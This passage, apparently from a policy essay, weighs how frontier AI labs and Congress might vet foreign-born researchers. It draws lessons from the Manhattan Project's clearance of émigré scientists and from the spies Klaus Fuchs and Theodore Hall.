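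Neither reform would help with military technology as long as the ITAR has its policy of denial for Chinese nationals. That policy would also complicate another IFP proposal, a "Project Paperclip 2.0" to recruit leading researchers, possibly including some from Chinese AI labs, for defense purposes. The original Project Paperclip brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. A recruit from a Chinese lab probably could not see the weapons data the job involved until they had a green card.

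### How the Manhattan Project cleared foreign scientists

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, employed more than 100,000 people and relied on foreign-born scientists for some of its most important work. Enrico Fermi, an Italian, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942. That December he led the team in Chicago that achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, and he became a US citizen only in July 1944. Hans Bethe, born in Germany and a citizen since 1941, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

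Army intelligence advised in 1940 against employing Fermi or the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard on secret work. The government employed both anyway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, proposed locking Szilard up as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused. Szilard kept working while Army agents followed him. In 1943 Groves also ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, the American-born director of Los Alamos, over security officers' objections to his communist associations, because he considered Oppenheimer essential.

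Groves was in effect weighing what each person could contribute against the risk. Today's clearance system allows much less of this. The closest equivalent for a non-citizen today, the Limited Access Authorization, excludes nuclear weapons data, so it could not have covered Fermi's later work.

British scientists joined the Manhattan Project under an agreement of August 1943, and about two dozen worked at Los Alamos. Britain naturalized some of them very quickly so that they could go. Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee who had helped show that a bomb was feasible, became a citizen within about a week. The project admitted Joseph Rotblat even though he refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Groves relied on the British government's assurance that it had vetted the team and did not investigate them himself.

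Groves also divided the work into compartments. Many operators at the uranium plant in Tennessee didn't know what they were producing, and he kept the British away from the plutonium factory in Washington state. Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax the rule inside Los Alamos, where scientists discussed each other's problems at a weekly colloquium. Oppenheimer thought the bomb would take longer without these discussions, but the openness also let a spy learn about more than his own job.

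### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He started giving secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and became a British citizen in 1942. In late 1943 he came to the United States with the British mission, and he later worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. He gave Moscow a detailed description of the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. He confessed in 1950.

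Fuchs therefore had both a new citizenship and an ally's approval, the two conditions that some of today's proposals would rely on. British intelligence had received a report in the 1930s that he was a communist, but didn't take it seriously enough. The wait for naturalization seems to have mattered little. Fuchs became a citizen after nine years in Britain, whereas Frisch got his citizenship in days and nobody has shown that he betrayed anything.

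Theodore Hall was born in New York and arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, aged 18. Later that year he contacted Soviet agents while on leave, and later passed them information about the plutonium bomb. He did so because he feared what would happen if only the United States had nuclear weapons, not because anyone had threatened his family or offered him a fortune. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because the evidence came from Soviet messages that the government didn't want to admit it could read.

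Historians have identified two more Soviet spies at Los Alamos, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, both also born in New York. A citizens-only rule would have stopped only one of the four, Fuchs, but he did the most damage, and supporters of such a rule can fairly argue that keeping him out would have been worth a lot. The rule would also have kept out the rest of the British mission, and Fermi until the last year of the war.

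### What a private lab can copy

A lab can copy the Manhattan Project's compartments and its practice of judging scientists individually. It can also learn from Groves's mistake of accepting Britain's clearance of Fuchs without examining it. If a US lab gives a British recruit easier access because Britain has vetted him, it should find out what the British checked.

Much of the rest of the security at Los Alamos depended on wartime powers. The Army put the laboratory on an isolated mesa, censored mail, listened to telephone calls and restricted travel, and scientists couldn't easily leave for a rival laboratory. Even with these powers, Groves's security officers didn't catch Fuchs or Hall during the war. Employees of a frontier lab live in apartments in San Francisco, carry phones and get offers from competitors.

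Unlike most foreign AI researchers, many of the émigrés who worked on the bomb had fled the governments it was meant to defeat, and had strong personal reasons to want Germany to lose. Mei came to California for a good job and may feel no hostility toward China. Her case is closer to that of Qian Xuesen, who did secret US work as a Chinese citizen before officials turned on him. The threat has also changed, because a country that stole the bomb's design still had to build enormous factories, while one that stole a model's weights could run them on chips it already had.

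### Family pressure and favoritism toward allies

The main objection to faster citizenship is that Mei's parents will still live in China after she becomes a citizen. Security officers there could threaten them just as easily, and she would be eligible for more sensitive work. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom the US Department of Justice has charged over a hidden recording device, had held a green card since 2020. He could have applied for citizenship under the ordinary rules at about the time OpenAI hired him. The charge remains unproven, but citizenship would not have made the alleged conduct any harder.

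Citizenship could let Mei move her parents out of reach, because adult citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards without an annual limit, and green card holders can't sponsor them at all. That works only if her parents want to move and the government processes the applications. Esterline found that US consulates issued nearly 6,000 fewer immigrant visas to citizens' parents in February 2026 than a year earlier, the largest fall in any group. Any siblings would face an annual cap and a wait of many years, and she couldn't sponsor her grandparents.

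Citizenship would make Mei eligible to be vetted for a clearance, but she would still have to pass the vetting to do classified work. Quick naturalization could make that harder. Adjudicators consider how deep a person's ties to America are, and someone with one year of residence after a green card will have had less time to form them. A judge denied a clearance to the Russian-born engineer described earlier even though he had lived in the country for about a decade. If Congress creates a fast path without changing how adjudicators treat family abroad, many of the new citizens may be unable to get clearances for the work they were naturalized to do.

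A fast path to citizenship could also attract spies, since a foreign intelligence service would get an agent naturalized several years earlier. Full vetting before naturalization would reduce that danger but not eliminate it. It would be a bad idea for Congress to extend to private employees the military rule under which people can lose their citizenship if they don't serve honorably. Such a rule could bind researchers to one company and let an angry employer threaten their citizenship, and courts might well strike it down.

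Exemptions for allies could put Chinese researchers at a disadvantage. If a researcher from an allied country can start on Monday while a Chinese colleague waits months for a license, managers will tend to give the first researcher the interesting work, even if nobody intends to discriminate. Over time the Chinese researcher may decide that she has no future at the lab, and students in Beijing may hear about it. Past departures suggest that most Chinese researchers who left the United States would go to China.

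Supporters can answer that the exemption places no new restriction on Mei, and that refusing Oliver access wouldn't help her. Fewer applications from allies could even let officials decide hers sooner. Those points are right, but a faster decision depends on the government using the time it saves to review the remaining applications. It would be better to introduce the exemption together with a deadline for deciding individual license applications, so that people who still need a license aren't left waiting.
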